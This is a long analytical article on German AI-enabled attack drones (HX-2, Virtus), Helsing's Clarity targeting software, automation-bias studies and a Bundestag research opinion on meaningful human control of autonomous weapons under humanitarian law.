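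Fog and sleet blur outlines further, and a tank whose engine has been off all night gives a thermal camera little heat to detect. The operator sees the same scene through the same camera, usually in video compressed by the radio link. The operator and the software therefore tend to become less accurate in the same conditions, so the operator isn't an independent safeguard.

Camouflage nets and the cages soldiers now weld over turrets break up the outline the network has learned. A network trained on pictures of tanks from before 2022 might miss a caged one or misclassify it as a shed. Smoke works even at the last moment. Köhler concedes that if a tank crew notices the HX-2 and fires smoke grenades, the drone can't correct for the vehicle's movement and will miss. He hopes future versions will break off and attack again once the smoke has cleared.

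The better a network recognizes the shape of a tank, the more reliably it will classify a good inflatable copy as a real one. Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes a drone but hurts nobody. Unfamiliar objects are more dangerous for civilians. A network trained only on tanks, trucks and howitzers has no label for a potato harvester, so it may give the harvester whichever known label fits best, sometimes with a high confidence score.

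Soldiers also make all of these mistakes, but a tired soldier who misreads a picture makes one error, whereas every HX-2 with the same software version will probably misread the same harvester in the same way. Helsing can, though, correct such an error in all of them with one update. Köhler says the company wrecked about 30 drones a week for two years, largely to collect data for a simulator in which it trains the software. That training should make the drones fly reliably, but it helps less with recognizing objects that nobody thought to put into the simulator.

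### A tank is not yet a lawful target

Even a perfect recogniser would only identify what an object is, not whether it may lawfully be attacked. Black told DW, for example, that the HX-2 can't detect whether its target has already been destroyed. A perfect recogniser would correctly label a burnt-out tank as a tank, but destroying it again normally offers no military advantage, so it would usually no longer count as a military objective. The label would also be correct if medics were pulling the crew out, when an attack could be a grave breach of the law.

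The same goes for a tank whose crew is surrendering, or one that the drone's own side captured yesterday. Calibre Defence writes that the HX-2's recognition "also performs context-related comparisons", but doesn't say what is being compared. Software can plausibly learn where tanks are usually found, such as on roads, but that kind of context doesn't settle whether an attack would be proportionate.

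In July 2025, Helsing's sales chief Simon Brünjes told journalists that Ukraine would not use automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens, according to Fiorenza in *Ukraine conflict*. Software is unlikely to mistake a kindergarten for a tank, so he was presumably thinking of vehicles near one, or of attacks without confirmation. By the time DW visited, Black's crew was using the AI to find targets and confirming them by hand. Either Ukraine had changed its policy or Brünjes had meant only the fully automatic version.

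### Hits and misses

The reported hit rate of these drones ranges from zero to almost 100 per cent, depending on the trial. In October 2025 the Virtus missed in all four strike attempts in front of British and German forces, according to Financial Times reporting that DroneXL (2026) summarises. The Jerusalem Post reports that two of the misses happened at a British army exercise in Kenya, where one drone caught fire on impact after a battery fault. Days earlier, in a trial in Germany that one observer called "a disaster for Stark", a Virtus had veered off course and its wreckage had come down in a wood.

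Stark replied that both exercises were experimental and that it had successfully flown more than a dozen missions in Kenya, according to Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. That may well be true, but a drone that can land again can fly many good missions and still miss whenever it dives. The company also said "we have crashed a hundred times", as quoted in The Spectator Australia, and presented crashing as its way of testing. This is a reasonable way to develop a drone, but it doesn't show how far the development had got. Helsing said that its HX-2 had hit nearly 100 per cent of its targets in trials with the same two armies that October.

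Two months later, Stark's reported results were much better. *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate* (Kohanets and Frolova) reports that General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior soldier, put the probability of destroying a target at more than 90 per cent for both drones. The article doesn't give the number of flights. "Destroying" was probably too strong a word, as STARK (2025) announced the first successful German test of a Virtus with its live warhead on 22 December, two weeks after news of Breuer's figure.

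The army has since tested the HX-2 and the Virtus with live warheads. The procurement office reported success at the Bundeswehr's technical centre in Meppen, in north-western Germany (Wiegold, 2026, *Bundeswehr startet Ausbildung an Kamikaze-Drohnen noch in diesem Jahr*). The drones had to hit set targets reliably, and their warheads had to detonate properly. The office dates the tests to the second week of November, but according to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), the Virtus had already passed at the end of August. *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026) reports that the tests cleared the way for first deliveries and training before the end of the year. The overall qualification is still under way. The FV-014 will go through its trials later,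 and so far Rheinmetall has mainly shown it to potential customers.

The results from Ukraine are much worse, at least for the HX-2. In January 2026 Bloomberg reported on an internal German defence ministry presentation dated 20 November 2025. Espreso's *Ukraine suspends orders for Helsing's AI drones following battlefield test setbacks* (2026) gives the details. Only 25 per cent of the HX-2s that Ukraine's 14th Regiment tried to launch at the front took off, and three people told Bloomberg that the catapult was to blame. The drones lacked some of the intended software for navigation, the final approach and finding targets by camera. Five people familiar with the drones also said that jamming near the front had cut the connection to the operators.

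Helsing disputed the launch figure, said it didn't know the presentation and called the hit rate of the first flights "encouraging". It also rejected Bloomberg's report that Ukraine had paused orders and said it had requests from more than six Ukrainian units, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. A ministry spokeswoman said the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. Its figures may still be right, since a ministry that pays for the drones has little reason to invent bad news about them.

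Die Welt reported a hit rate of 35 per cent for the HX-2 in Ukraine, along with unstable video and limited target acquisition, according to Militarnyi's *WELT*. This can't describe the same set of drones as the 25 per cent figure unless it excludes failed launches, because a drone that doesn't launch can't hit a target. Helsing later told DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment. That is probably the fairest summary, though it applies to the encouraging results too. On the mission that DW watched, the motor failed to start at first, and the drone had trouble connecting to its ground station. The crew hit a truck on its next mission, in better weather. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's older HF-1 had also begun badly and now hits more than half its targets in that sector, so the HX-2's early failures may be fixable.

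Militarnyi's *German Companies TDW and STARK Successfully Test LION STRIKE 110 Warhead* reports that Ukraine has used the Virtus since summer 2025 and made several successful strikes with it, but gives no hit rate. In the Virtus's first strike, a Vector reconnaissance drone found the target and supplied the coordinates, so the strike is better evidence of how the Virtus flies than of its ability to recognise targets.

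The Bundeswehr expects an effective hit rate of at least 25 per cent under combat conditions, according to hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026), so it doesn't seem to count on 90 per cent in a war. At the average prices of the first order, four drones per hit would cost roughly €250,000 with the HX-2 and €490,000 with the Virtus, still far less than a modern tank. Even 25 per cent may be optimistic against a prepared enemy. hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 Russian Lancet and Molniya attack drones in the week to 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them, about 91 per cent. Against such a defence, drones that hit nine times out of ten on a range would reach and hit their targets about 8 per cent of the time. The count is Ukraine's own and the German drones may be harder to stop, but the estimate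 shows why a good result on a range doesn't carry over to a battle.

As with the hits at Rūdninkai, none of these rates shows how often the drones attack the wrong object.

### What the army has not disclosed

The Bundeswehr has apparently not said whether its HX-2 and Virtus drones are technically able to attack without human confirmation and, if so, who can turn that mode on. This is the most important gap in the available information, because a lock that only the manufacturer can open protects much better against unconfirmed attacks than a menu setting that a sergeant can change under fire.

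The army has not explained what its drones do if the link fails before anyone has confirmed a target. They could fly home, crash in a safe place, keep circling or attack, and a programmer has to choose one in advance. The army has also not published which kinds of objects the software recognises, how often it marks the wrong one, how many drones one soldier controls, or how late that soldier can abort a dive. It is unclear whether experience from Ukraine applies, since the Ukrainian drones lacked some of the software and the German ones may have all of it.

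Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An enemy who knew which objects the software misses would paint its tanks to avoid detection. A Bundestag paper records that in an earlier parliamentary term, the government classified answers about drones because they could have been used to infer the Bundeswehr's capabilities. But it is hard to see how an enemy would benefit from learning that a German drone never attacks without confirmation, if that is the case. Members of parliament can read classified answers, so they could at least find out whether it is.

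The answers may also change with later software, since Wiegold writes that neither system is fully developed. He notes that German law treats these drones as munitions, so they don't need the certification an aircraft would. That speeds up the purchase, and it probably also means one fewer authority examines the software before soldiers use it.

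## Clarity: software that recommends targets

Helsing's Clarity software can help produce the kind of target report that triggers an HX-2 attack. German troops first tested it at Rūdninkai a few days before the drone demonstration, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. Freuding called both kinds of system indispensable for modern warfare.

### From sensor data to a proposed target

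Clarity takes in data from satellites, drones and other sensors, along with public sources, written reports and the unit's existing systems. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Helsing Clarity aims to ‘connect what is seen to what is struck’* that hundreds of AI agents, programs that each carry out a specialised task, then work on this material in parallel. The agents share an "ontology", a common description of how the data relate to each other. Suppose a drone films a tracked vehicle at the edge of a forest, and a scout's report from an hour earlier mentions a tank nearby. If these are in separate systems, someone has to read both to notice the connection. Software with a common ontology can link them as possible sightings of the same tank.

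Clarity produces a map of possible enemy equipment and positions, with each assessment linked to its evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026). Bloomberg's *Helsing Unveils AI Military Software To Challenge Palantir* (2026) reports that it also provides information about suitable weapons. hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) describes it as a platform for both recognising and assigning targets. The choice of weapon also matters legally, because Article 57 requires attackers to choose means that reduce civilian harm. Helsing has apparently not explained whether Clarity takes civilian harm into account when it suggests a weapon, or only factors such as range and effect on the target.

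Helsing says the soldier reviews the evidence, selects each object to attack and authorises every transfer of data to a weapon. Clarity nominates a target only if independent sources agree, confidence is high and an operator confirms, and it records each decision with the name of the person who made it. If the weapon is an HX-2, its operator confirms the target again once the drone has found it. These checks are of much use only if each person assesses the target afresh, and a drone operator who knows that a colleague has already approved a tank will probably not search very hard for reasons to doubt it.

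Almost all of this information comes from Helsing's own launch statement of 11 November. The company named no military customers and did not say when Clarity would enter service. *Helsing utmanar Palantir med nytt militärsystem* (Stenlund, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Helsing had tested the technology in Ukraine. Reuters gives no results from Rūdninkai.

Helsing also told the newspaper that Clarity can determine whether people are at a particular place. That could help an officer find out whether anyone is in the school beside the tank. The company said it doesn't intend Clarity for tracking individuals in order to kill them, but that doesn't necessarily mean the software can't be used that way.

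### Uranos KI

The army already has a related project, Uranos KI ("KI" is the German abbreviation for AI), meant for the brigade in Lithuania. It will combine data from radars, drones, cameras, satellites and lasers into a current picture of an area so that fewer soldiers can watch more ground, according to *German army preparing to introduce dozens of AI systems from 2027*, which cites the business daily Handelsblatt. Airbus and Quantum Systems are competing against Helsing and the robot maker ARX Robotics. Each team is to deliver four systems for parallel tests before the Bundeswehr picks a winner, as osna.fm's *Germany Contracts Airbus, Helsing for AI-Powered Surveillance System* reports. Handelsblatt estimated the cost at about €170 million, while osna.fm puts it at just over €135 million. Mittler Report's *wwi mail-service* (2025) covers Uranos KI in its report on the purchases that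 the Bundestag's budget committee approved in December 2025. An earlier plan, described in heise online's *Surveillance AI for the Bundeswehr*, would have given the brigade the winning system as early as 2026, but osna.fm now expects first use in 2027. Uranos KI is meant to show soldiers what is in an area, while Clarity also prepares attacks on what is found there. In practice the difference may be small, since a map with every enemy tank marked on it is already close to a target list.

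The Bundeswehr is separately evaluating 30 AI tools to speed up battlefield decisions. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads its cyber command, expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full use in 2028, Reuters reported in September. Stenlund writes that Helsing and three or four other European companies should receive initial contracts to test their systems with the German forces. So Clarity looks like one candidate the army is testing, and may never become its standard software.

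### How advice differs from an autonomous weapon

Clarity is decision-support software that gives a person information and advice. Under the ICRC's definition it isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human selects each target. It also isn't tied to drones, since an operator could pass its coordinates to the crew of a howitzer with no AI. It is therefore debatable whether such software needs an Article 36 review, which covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare".

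If the operator of a decision-support system falls asleep, nothing happens, whereas a weapon that fires unless someone stops it will fire even if its supervisor is asleep. An army that wants a safe default should therefore prefer decision support, even if both systems use the same recognition software.

If an operator approves every proposal within two seconds, the same targets are hit as if the software had fired by itself, although a human formally selected each one. Such reflexive approval would hardly meet the Research Services' criterion that a human must be able to intervene effectively. The software also determines what the operator looks at. The operator can reject a wrong proposal, but is much less likely to notice something that was never on the list, such as a clinic behind the proposed target.

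Companies advertise speed, which makes careful review harder. Systematic, whose command software will exchange data with Helsing's, told DSEI Gateway, the news service of a London arms fair, that its product can deliver a decision within three to six seconds, depending on the user. That figure doesn't describe Clarity. Helsing wants to compete with Maven, a system made by the American company Palantir. Stenlund, citing the Financial Times, writes that Maven helped the US military carry out more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though many teams presumably worked at the same time.

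### Twenty tanks among a thousand objects

The value of a quick confirmation depends on how many of the proposals are wrong. In an invented example, software scans 1,000 objects, of which 20 are tanks and 980 are tractors, lorries, sheds or wrecks. It finds 95 per cent of the tanks and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects.

It therefore flags 19 of the 20 tanks and about 20 other objects (2 per cent of 980 is 19.6). The soldier gets about 39 alerts, slightly more than half of them false.

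A salesman could truthfully call this software 98 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 979 of the 1,000 objects correctly. A soldier who has heard that figure may well assume that an alert is 98 per cent likely to be a tank. The real likelihood is 49 per cent because, as with the tractors in the farming district, non-tanks far outnumber tanks.

At five seconds per alert, the soldier finishes in a little over three minutes. They have to reject 20 objects that the software wrongly flagged as tanks, and these are likely to be the hardest to tell apart from real tanks. If they catch 15 of the 20 and approve all the real tanks, they order 24 strikes, five of them on something that isn't a tank. If they approve every alert, they order 20 strikes on things that aren't tanks.

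Helsing's rule that independent sources must agree is aimed at this problem, and it could help enormously. Suppose a second sensor looks at the same objects and has the same error rates:

| Rule for an alert | Tanks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of alerts that are tanks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One source | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| Two sources that err independently | 18 | 0.4 | 98% |
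| Two sources that make the same errors | 19 | about 20 | 49% |

The rule causes one more missed tank, but it nearly eliminates the false alerts if the errors are independent. A camera and a radar that detects metal may be fooled by different things, but both could mistake a burnt-out tank for a working one. Two drones with the same recognition model will tend to make the same mistakes. A written report may look like a separate source even though its author was watching the drone's video. Helsing has apparently not said how Clarity tests whether its sources are independent. The company's "high confidence" condition doesn't solve this problem, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong identification.

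### Experiments on automation bias

In the example, the soldier's ability to reject false alerts determines whether there are five wrong strikes or 20. Psychologists have studied this ability for decades. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that watched the instruments and some without. The instruments were always correct, and the aid was usually correct. When the aid failed to report an event, students with the aid noticed it 59 per cent of the time, against 97 per cent for those without one. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the instruments in front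 of them contradicted it.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, describes an experiment closer to a drone strike. More than 500 people, in a laboratory or online, watched a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its mark, said which it was, and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in more than half of the cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to roughly 50. The task was very hard by design, so people had good reason to want help, but random advice could not help them. A soldier with a blurred picture and a few seconds to decide is in a similar position, except that real software would be right much more often than chance.

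In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. This could be a problem for an army that gives its soldiers a short course on a new system, although the study measured general familiarity with AI, not training on a particular tool.

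None of these experiments used trained soldiers and a real targeting system. Soldiers practise more than students, and their mistakes have worse consequences, but they are also tired and may be under fire. In one well-known wartime case, in March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board later noted that the army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

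Better software would produce fewer false alerts, but it could also make people worse at catching those that remain. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. A soldier who has seen 99 correct alerts in a row may be similarly poor at noticing that the hundredth is false.

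Clarity's log might reduce such errors because it puts a soldier's name beside every approval. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer of these errors if they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The log would also show who had confirmed a wrong target, but it remains open how much responsibility that operator would bear (Linnemann, 2026, in *Clarity*, a report for the German trade press). It would be unfair to blame a soldier for approving one bad alert among 39 if the army had allowed five seconds for each.

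### What the software could improve

Drones and satellites in Ukraine produce far more imagery than analysts can process by hand, according to The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military*, and Helsing says units still assemble much of the overall picture manually. Without software such as Clarity, nobody looks at most of the imagery, including images that would have shown a school bus arriving.

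The invented example also supports the other side. A soldier who inspects all 1,000 objects alone, at five seconds each, needs 83 minutes and will start making mistakes well before the end. Software cuts the list to 39. If the soldier still has 83 minutes, that leaves more than two minutes for each alert, enough to zoom in, read the scout's report and ask for another drone to look. Used this way, decision support would probably make wrong strikes rarer than they are today. But an army can instead use the saved time to strike more targets per hour, which would again leave the soldier five seconds for each one.

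A dispute over Maven shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. In February 2026 an American strike hit a school in Iran and killed many people, and the Financial Times linked Maven to the targeting process behind it, according to Stenlund. Palantir blamed human error, not AI. The company has an interest in that answer, but it may be correct. People have bombed the wrong buildings without AI, usually because of old maps or bad intelligence, and software that checks new pictures against an old target list could catch some of these mistakes. But if a person approved a wrong target because the software showed it as verified, the software also contributed to the error.

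The Bundeswehr could test how carefully its own soldiers check Clarity's proposals. During an exercise, it could add known false targets to the proposals and count how many the soldiers approve when they have five seconds per alert and when they have a minute. Airport security services test their screeners' attention in the same way, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The test should take little extra work because Clarity already logs each decision by name.

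## The parliamentary research service's opinion of 6 November 2026

Nicole Gohlke, a Left Party member of the Bundestag, asked the parliament's Research Services when a soldier's part in an attack counts as real control over it. They finished their 23-page answer on 6 November 2026. Later that month, the press relied on this document when it reported legal doubts about the army's new drones.

### The question and the status of the answer

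According to the Bundestag opinion, Gohlke asked what current humanitarian law requires of human control over weapons with autonomous functions. In particular, she asked under what conditions a person's part in the decision gives control that is both effective in fact and sufficient in law. Control can be effective without being legally sufficient. An operator who watches the video closely and can stop the drone at any moment has effective control over it. But if nobody has told the operator that the building behind the tank is a school, the operator still hasn't made the assessment the law requires.

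According to Monroy, Gohlke also asked how the legal requirements fit with kamikaze drones. The Research Services' version of the question doesn't mention them, although the file name on the parliament's website includes the German word for drones.

The opinion became public on 24 November, two days after the tactical tests began in Lithuania. Wiegold, who had a copy, wrote that day that the parliament had not yet put it online, but Monroy's article of the same date links to it on the parliament's website. The timing is probably one reason the press reported a general study of autonomous weapons as a story about two particular drones.

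According to a notice at the front of the Bundestag opinion, it was commissioned for one member, and responsibility for it lies with its authors and the head of their department, which covers European and international law, foreign affairs and security. The opinion doesn't express the view of the Bundestag, its organs or its administration, and it reflects the situation only as of the day the authors finished it. Members did not vote on it, and it is not binding on courts, ministers or soldiers.

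The opinion's weight therefore depends on its reasoning and sources. For example, the introduction says the UN talks are pursuing a two-tier approach to regulation, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. The footnotes cite an ICRC advocacy paper and a Human Rights Watch statement, and both organisations campaign for such rules. A reader who skipped the footnotes could easily mistake the campaigners' proposal for something states had agreed on.

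### How the argument runs

The Bundestag opinion starts with the prevailing, though not legally binding, definition of an autonomous weapon. In the opinion's wording, such a weapon performs the three critical functions of identifying, selecting and attacking a target without a human directly steering or confirming each attack.

The word "confirming" in this definition matters for the German drones because it excludes an HX-2 that waits for its operator's approval. The UN expert group's description from September, as Monroy gives it, refers instead to weapons that *can* identify, select and engage a target without needing a human. Under that wording, a drone whose owner has switched off its autonomous mode might still count as an autonomous weapon. Lawyers who agree on all the facts about the HX-2 could therefore disagree about whether it is an autonomous weapon.

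On distinction, proportionality and precautions, the Research Services separate judgements that people can make beforehand from those that someone has to make on the spot. Before launch, an officer can establish that nobody lives in a forest clearing and decide that destroying a tank there would justify some burnt trees, but can't decide what to do if the crew climbs out with its hands up. The Research Services accept advance assessment in principle. But they write that autonomous weapons reach their limits especially in complex legal assessments, and that on-the-spot decisions "meet with ethical and legal concerns" if a machine takes them. German lawyers often use that impersonal phrase for their own doubts, so the Research Services probably share these concerns.

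The introduction's description of proportionality as a relation between means and ends is imprecise. German constitutional law uses the word that way, but the law of war compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage. Firing ten drones at one broken-down lorry in an empty desert would be disproportionate in the everyday sense, but it wouldn't violate the rule, because no civilian would be harmed.

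#### Rules that presuppose a human

The opinion's next section covers what the Research Services call *humanspezifische Normvoraussetzungen*, roughly "conditions in the legal rules that only a human can fulfil". Dederer (2018), in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)*, had already reported the view of some lawyers that the basic rules of humanitarian law inherently presuppose human decisions. If that is correct, the law already excludes fully autonomous lethal weapons and no new treaty would be needed to ban them.

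The wording of the law offers some support, because Article 57 addresses people. Courts also judge those people by a human standard. In the Galić case of 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Nobody has worked out what a "reasonable" targeting program would be.

The same wording also permits a weaker conclusion. A reasonable person could consider a particular weapon, area and hour, and expect no excessive harm from letting the weapon choose among the tanks there. A human would then have made the judgement that the law presupposes, but about a group of possible strikes rather than each one. This reading depends on whether one judgement can cover a whole group of attacks. If it can't, autonomous weapons would already be unlawful. The Research Services evidently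 don't go that far, since they conclude that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves.

Dederer begins with the case of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when satellites reported a handful of American missiles. Petrov judged the alarm to be false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, a consideration that wasn't in the sensor data. The case illustrates well what people mean by understanding the context, but it is weak evidence that humans generally do this better than machines, because mistakes such as trusting a false alarm about a single tank get no publicity.

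#### Several meanings of control

If humans have to make some of the judgements, the law has to describe how much influence they must keep, and states and lawyers have proposed several phrases for this. The Bundestag opinion uses "meaningful" and "effective", separated by a slash, in the title of its chapter on the criteria. Marxsen writes of "relevant" human control. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from a Pentagon directive, and avoids the word "control" there. The American phrase suggests that a commander can exercise the necessary judgement before launch, while "effective control" suggests more strongly that someone can still influence the weapon afterwards.

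In English, "control" can mean either checking a machine or steering it. The German word *Kontrolle* often means checking, as in a ticket inspection, while *Steuerung* means guiding a machine. An operator who approves a target and then watches the drone dive is checking it but not steering it. The Research Services use both German words in the title of their chapter on human control.

The Research Services also have a deeper disagreement with Dahlmann and colleagues about the purpose of the concept of human control. For Dahlmann and colleagues, human control is the central element that distinguishes remotely operated weapons from lethal autonomous ones, so a lethal autonomous weapon lacks it more or less by definition. The Research Services treat control as a matter of degree and ask how much of it people can keep over a weapon that is already autonomous, for example by limiting where it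 flies. Monroy quotes a passage that fits this approach, according to which less human interaction may be necessary in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

Both uses are reasonable, but mixing them causes confusion. If a politician promises that the army will never give up human control, she may mean that a soldier will confirm every strike, but a lawyer may take this to mean only that somebody will set sensible limits before launch.

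### The five criteria

The Research Services name five criteria for meaningful or effective control: information about the system and an understanding of it, predictability, monitoring with an opportunity to intervene, effective means of intervention, and attribution of responsibility. They discuss all five in about four pages. The following examples are invented and involve drones like those the army is buying.

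**Understanding of the system.** An officer has to know what the weapon does well enough to judge whether to use it in a given situation. This doesn't require knowing how every connection in a neural network works, since almost nobody could then lawfully use one. Gunners know how far from the aiming point their shells tend to land, and keep that distance from a village, without needing to know the chemistry of the propellant. Similarly, a drone's operator would need to know how often its software mistakes a tractor for a tank in sleet, and from what height. If the army trains an officer for a week on the drone's menus but doesn't mention that the software struggles with farm machinery, the officer could operate the drone perfectly and still fail this criterion, although most of the blame would lie with whoever designed the course. The criterion therefore places demands on the manufacturer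 and the ministry as well as the soldier.

**Predictability** is different from understanding. People can understand how dice work without being able to predict a throw, and they can predict what a microwave oven will do without understanding it. For a weapon that searches by itself, predictability also depends on where and how long it searches. In a farming district, for example, an average of one civilian vehicle that the software would mistake for a tank might enter each 10 square kilometres every hour. During a ten-minute search of 10 square kilometres, an average of 0.17 such vehicles would appear, so the chance of at least one is about 15 per cent. During a fifty-minute search of 100 square kilometres, the average would be more than eight, and at least one would be practically certain to appear, even though the drone's software and error rate are the same. A technical certificate that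 calls the drone "predictable" is therefore little evidence of how predictable a particular search will be. Even a 15 per cent chance may be far too high if the drone attacks without confirmation.

**Monitoring and an opportunity to intervene.** Someone must be able to see what the weapon is doing and to stop it. Suppose a soldier has ten drones in the air and a screen that shows one video at a time. The soldier is nominally monitoring all ten, because each has a working camera, link and abort command, but nine are unwatched at any moment. If the soldier switched videos every six seconds, each drone would go unwatched for 54 seconds at a time, long enough for a bus to arrive. The opinion has a separate passage on swarms.

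**Effective intervention.** The titles of this criterion and the monitoring criterion sound almost identical, since *Eingriff* and *Intervention* mean nearly the same thing in German. The difference is apparently the word "effective". If an abort button comes too late, a person can intervene but can't change the result.

A drone diving at 220 km/h covers about 61 metres a second. Suppose the video reaches the operator after half a second, the operator needs two seconds to notice a car beside the tank and react, and the command takes another half second to arrive. The drone flies 183 metres in that time. If the car appeared when the drone was 300 metres away, 117 metres remain, which leaves just under two seconds to steer the drone into a field. If the car appeared at 150 metres, the drone hits before the command reaches it. The operator therefore cannot intervene in the last stretch of any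 dive, even if the manual provides for it. A slower dive would shorten that stretch but give the enemy more time to shoot the drone down.

Automation bias can also make intervention fail. An army could meet the technical half of this criterion with a faster radio and still fail the other half because its soldiers never overrule the system.

A decision must be traceable to a person who answers for it. Dahlmann told the Bundestag hearing in 2023 that a norm of human control is important because it allows responsibility to be attributed, both legally and ethically. Dederer had described responsibility and liability for violations by autonomous weapons as insufficiently settled. Responsibility could be unclear, for example, if a drone destroyed a lorry full of refugees after a programmer had updated the recognition model the week before, a staff officer had approved the list of targets, and an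 operator had confirmed the lorry on a blurred picture.

State responsibility is easier to establish than individual guilt. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, Germany is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whatever software they used. But its code of crimes under international law punishes a disproportionate attack only if the attacker regarded the excessive civilian harm as certain. An operator who sincerely believed the label "military truck" didn't expect any civilian harm. The programmer didn't attack anyone, and the staff officer never saw the lorry. Quite possibly no court would convict any of them, although everyone agrees that the strike was a terrible mistake.

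This criterion also differs from the rest because an army can meet it on paper by ordering a soldier to sign for every strike. That makes the soldier responsible without giving them any more control. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they could understand the system, foresee roughly what it would do, and stop it in time.

### Proposals, with some law behind them

The five criteria are proposals and not binding law. In the opinion's introduction, the Research Services write that the criteria "are proposed" to make the concept of human control workable, and they discuss the criteria's legal character in a separate section. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons that could contain them. In a passage Wiegold quotes, the Research Services also write that the law doesn't prescribe which decisions a human must take part in, or to what extent.

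The criteria can't all be strict requirements, because some existing weapons don't meet them. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and its crew often can't see where it lands. Some guided missiles find their target after launch and can't be given further commands. If the law required effective intervention to be possible up to the last second of every attack, most artillery would be unlawful, and no army or court thinks it is. The government made a related point when it told members of the Bundestag that international and constitutional law set the same requirements for armed unmanned systems as for other weapons, according to the parliamentary news service's notice *Vorgaben beim Einsatz bewaffneter unbemannter Systeme* (16 November 2026).

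The comparison with a shell is limited, though, because a shell is in the air for perhaps a minute and lands near a point that a person chose, while a loitering munition can circle for up to an hour, during which almost everything about the target area can change. The longer the gap between the last human judgement and the explosion, the more it matters whether someone can watch and intervene.

The criteria also have indirect legal force. An officer who doesn't know what the software confuses with a tank can hardly meet the duty under Article 57 to verify targets, and nobody can call off an unlawful attack without watching it. Failing a criterion can therefore be good evidence of a violation in a particular case, though it isn't a violation in itself. A prosecutor would charge the officer with breaching the duty to verify and use the officer's ignorance of the system as proof.

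A weapon probably doesn't have to meet all five criteria at once, either. In a passage on lost links that Wiegold reproduces, the Research Services write that losing the ability to intervene or abort doesn't by itself make the principle of human control meaningless. This implies that people can make up for a weakness in one criterion through another, for instance by keeping the search area so small that little can go wrong.

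### Lawful in principle, unlawful for now?

The Research Services conclude that autonomous functions are not unlawful in themselves. This seems hard to reconcile with another statement from the opinion, reported by Monroy, that automated identification and selection of targets are critical functions that currently can't comply with international law without human intervention. The reason he cites from the opinion is that deciding whether a person or object has become a legitimate target requires "a contextual understanding" that algorithms can't provide.

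The wording helps readers judge how far to rely on each statement. German has a separate verb form for reported speech, so a writer can show with one letter that a claim is someone else's. English translations usually lose this distinction.

| Statement | Form in which it reached the public | Whose view it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous functions are not unlawful per se | Verbatim German, as a direct statement that opens the summary | The Research Services' own |
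| The law doesn't fix which decisions must involve a human | Verbatim German, as a direct statement | The Research Services' own |
| Losing the ability to intervene doesn't by itself end human control | Verbatim German, as a direct statement | The Research Services' own |
| A weapon without a link must keep to one target that a person identified beforehand | Verbatim German, in reported speech after "it is demanded, for instance" | Other people's, which the Research Services pass on |
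| Identification and selection can't currently be lawful without human intervention | Monroy's English paraphrase | Unclear: their own or a view they report |

The statement that autonomy is not unlawful in itself is well supported, since the introduction to the Bundestag opinion also states directly that such systems don't violate international law as a matter of principle. The statement about critical functions is less certain. Monroy quotes only two or three words of the argument, and the paraphrase doesn't show whether the original sentence was a finding or a summary of someone's position. Monroy's phrase "the opinion states" suggests a finding, but a journalist might also use it for a view that the Research Services merely describe.

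The two statements don't necessarily contradict each other, even if the Research Services assert both. One is about autonomous functions as such, and the other is about what they can do at present. Similarly, a rule that bridges must carry their load doesn't ban glass bridges, but nobody can lawfully open one if no available glass is strong enough. In the summary that Wiegold quotes, the Research Services themselves connect the two statements by saying that the necessary degree of human intervention depends primarily on the state of technology and on what the particular weapon can do.

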